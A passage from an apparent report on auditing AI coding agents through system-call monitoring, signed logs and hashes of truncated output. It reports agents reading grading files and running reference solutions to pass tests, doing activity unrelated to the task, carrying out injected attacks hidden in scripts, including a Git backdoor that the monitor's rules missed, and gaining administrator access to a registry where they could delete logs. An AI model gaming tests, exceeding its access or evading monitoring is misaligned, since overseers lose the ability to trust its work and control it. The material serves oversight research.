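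In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than the runs in a set that included a different task. The test was fairly easy because the different task was always the one whose written guidance was least like the original's, so the result doesn't show how well the method would separate two similar coding tasks.

They then looked at the pairs of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports and flagged a pair if any of its three runs showed the behaviour in question.

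| | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations with three passing runs | 21 | 27 | 40 | 88 |
| Activity unrelated to the task | 3 | 11 | 2 | 16 |
| Read the files used for grading | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Reached the result without the skill's guidance | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The 16 combinations with unrelated activity are 18% of the total, but the rate was 41% for DeepSeek's model and 5% for OpenAI's. The activity also varied widely in seriousness. In one flagged run, an agent checking citations tried ordinary web searches after Crossref returned no clear match, which many users would consider sensible. Reading the grading files is much closer to cheating, and in two tasks DeepSeek's model ran the reference solution instead of working out the answer.

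These figures show what passing tests can hide, but not how much was missing from the transcripts, because the researchers didn't count how many cases a reader of the transcript would have caught. The web searches, for example, were in the transcript as ordinary commands. When the researchers couldn't work out an agent's intent from the system-level report, they went back to the transcript.

The security test is more relevant to missing evidence, because its attacks hid their harmful commands in scripts. It used one attack from each of five categories. Each attack had five runs with the malicious instruction and five without, for a total of 50. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy's rules detected 14 of those 18, including every case of data theft, file destruction, denial of service and malware installation.

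It missed all four backdoors. In that attack, the script adds an outside address to the project's Git settings so that the agent might later send code there. This changes only a file inside the project, which the rules allow, and nothing leaves the machine until someone uses the address. AgentSpy recorded the change, but an analyst would have to know to look for it.

None of the 32 runs without an attack raised a false alarm, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The tasks ran in a prepared environment where connections to the model provider were already approved. On a developer's own machine, the agent may need dozens of legitimate services, and someone would have to maintain a much longer list of approved connections.

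Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from the recording, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. Like King and colleagues, they ran each agent in its own isolated environment, which many developers don't do.

### What a signature on a log proves

A recording is useful as evidence only if investigators can trust that nobody has changed it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signing agents' logs and linking them to the code the agents produced. Both work at JFrog, which sells software storage systems, and their proposal relies on that kind of storage.

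In this design, a collector on the user's machine captures each session and uploads the log to a registry. When someone commits the finished code (saves it as a new version in Git), the collector writes a statement. The statement names the commit, the models and tools involved and the person responsible, and includes a hash of every session log. The collector then signs it with a cryptographic key that the agent can't use.

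Before the code goes into production, a separate program checks the signature and recalculates the hashes. It blocks the release if a hash no longer matches or the statement is missing.

The signature doesn't prove that the log was complete or true. If a developer ran a second session through a client that the collector didn't cover, the signed statement would omit that session and still be valid. If a hook had shortened a tool result, the signature would protect the shortened version. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge both problems and recommend treating a missing session as a reason to stop, though a gate can do that only if it has evidence that the session existed.

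Their sample log records that the agent wrote a new file called `rate_limit.py`, but the hash it gives for the result is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The example is invented and the hash is presumably a placeholder. A signature on a real log with the same mistake would still be valid.

In the sample, the collector signs the statement 20 minutes after the user's first message. Anyone who can change the log during those 20 minutes gets a valid signature on the altered version, so the design depends on keeping the log out of the agent's reach from the start.

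Protecting a signed log from agents may be difficult in practice. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in July through an installation of Artifactory, JFrog's own package registry, and they gained administrator access to it. An agent with that access could delete a signed log, though it couldn't rewrite one unnoticed without the signing key. Kainan and Hershman describe their system's components but don't report a deployment, so it is unclear how well the system would withstand such an attack.

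### Hashes of omitted output

The same technique could help when a client truncates a long output. The client could send the provider a hash of the complete text, along with its length and the command's exit status. Anyone who later produced the full log could then prove it was complete by showing that its hash matches.

| Extra information | Size | What the provider could establish | What it still wouldn't know |
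|---|---|---|---|
| Exit status | A few bytes | Whether the command reported success | Whether it did harm, since `sync_cache.sh` also reported success |
| Length of the full output | A few bytes | How much text is missing | What the text says |
| Hash of the full output | 32 bytes | Whether a copy that turns up later is genuine | What the text says, if nobody kept a copy |
| Hashes of 100 separate blocks | 3,200 bytes | Whether each block is genuine | What is in any block the customer withholds |
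| Files opened and hosts contacted | Possibly thousands of entries | What the command touched | Which data it sent |

The first three would add very little data. A 32-byte hash for each of the 432,510 tool calls in Zhu and colleagues' dataset would total about 14 MB. The client could send the hash outside the text that the model reads, so it wouldn't use any of the context window.

Hashing a log in separate blocks would let a customer cooperate without disclosing all of it. If a 400,000-character log is hashed in blocks of 4,000 characters and one block contains a password, the customer could withhold that block and hand over the other 99. The provider could use the hashes to confirm that those 99 were unchanged.

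A plain hash can reveal a short text, though. If a command prints only a four-digit code, the provider can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the client can add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep the number on the user's machine. The customer would disclose the number only with the log.

The client computes the hash on a machine that the user controls, so a dishonest user could modify the client to send the hash of an invented log. But they would have to invent the log before sending the hash, without knowing what an investigator would later ask. A hash therefore protects better against a user who edits the log after an accident than against an attacker who planned ahead.

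None of this works unless someone keeps the full text. Claude Code may never have saved the `release.sh` log that a hash would verify. Saving the output of failed commands on the user's machine, as the client already does for successful ones, would probably help investigators more than any hash, without sending the provider anything new.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Keeping more complete records also creates more places from which secrets can leak. If a test prints a password, any archive of transcripts will contain it. Employees may reasonably object to an employer reading all their prompts.

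System-call records contain less text, but file names alone can identify a customer or an unannounced product. On a personal machine, the records could also cover programs unrelated to the agent. AgentSpy limits its system-call log to the agent's user account and the programs the agent starts, which is a sensible minimum for anyone recording system calls.

Companies with trade secrets have good reason to keep such records from the provider as well. Hashes let them do this and make deletion easier to accept, since a company can delete a log that contains personal data and keep the signed statement that the log existed.

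A record can be useful without any of the text. Before publishing their dataset, Zhu and colleagues removed all messages and tool outputs and kept only character counts, token counts, times and pseudonyms. That was enough to study how agents work. A reader could also use such data to spot an unusually long tool result, but not to tell whether `release.sh` had uploaded customer data.

Storing logs costs little. If a thousand developers each had as many logs as Willison, the total would be 379 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Analysing logs costs far more; the bill for the July transcripts was $400,000. It therefore makes sense to keep local logs widely but analyse them only when something goes wrong, and to record system calls only for agents that work unattended or have access to valuable credentials.

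The law may partly determine how long to keep them. Kainan and Hershman note that the EU's AI Act will require companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep their logs for at least six months, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The rule doesn't automatically cover a coding agent used to build another product, so the 30-day default will still apply to many developers unless their employer changes it.
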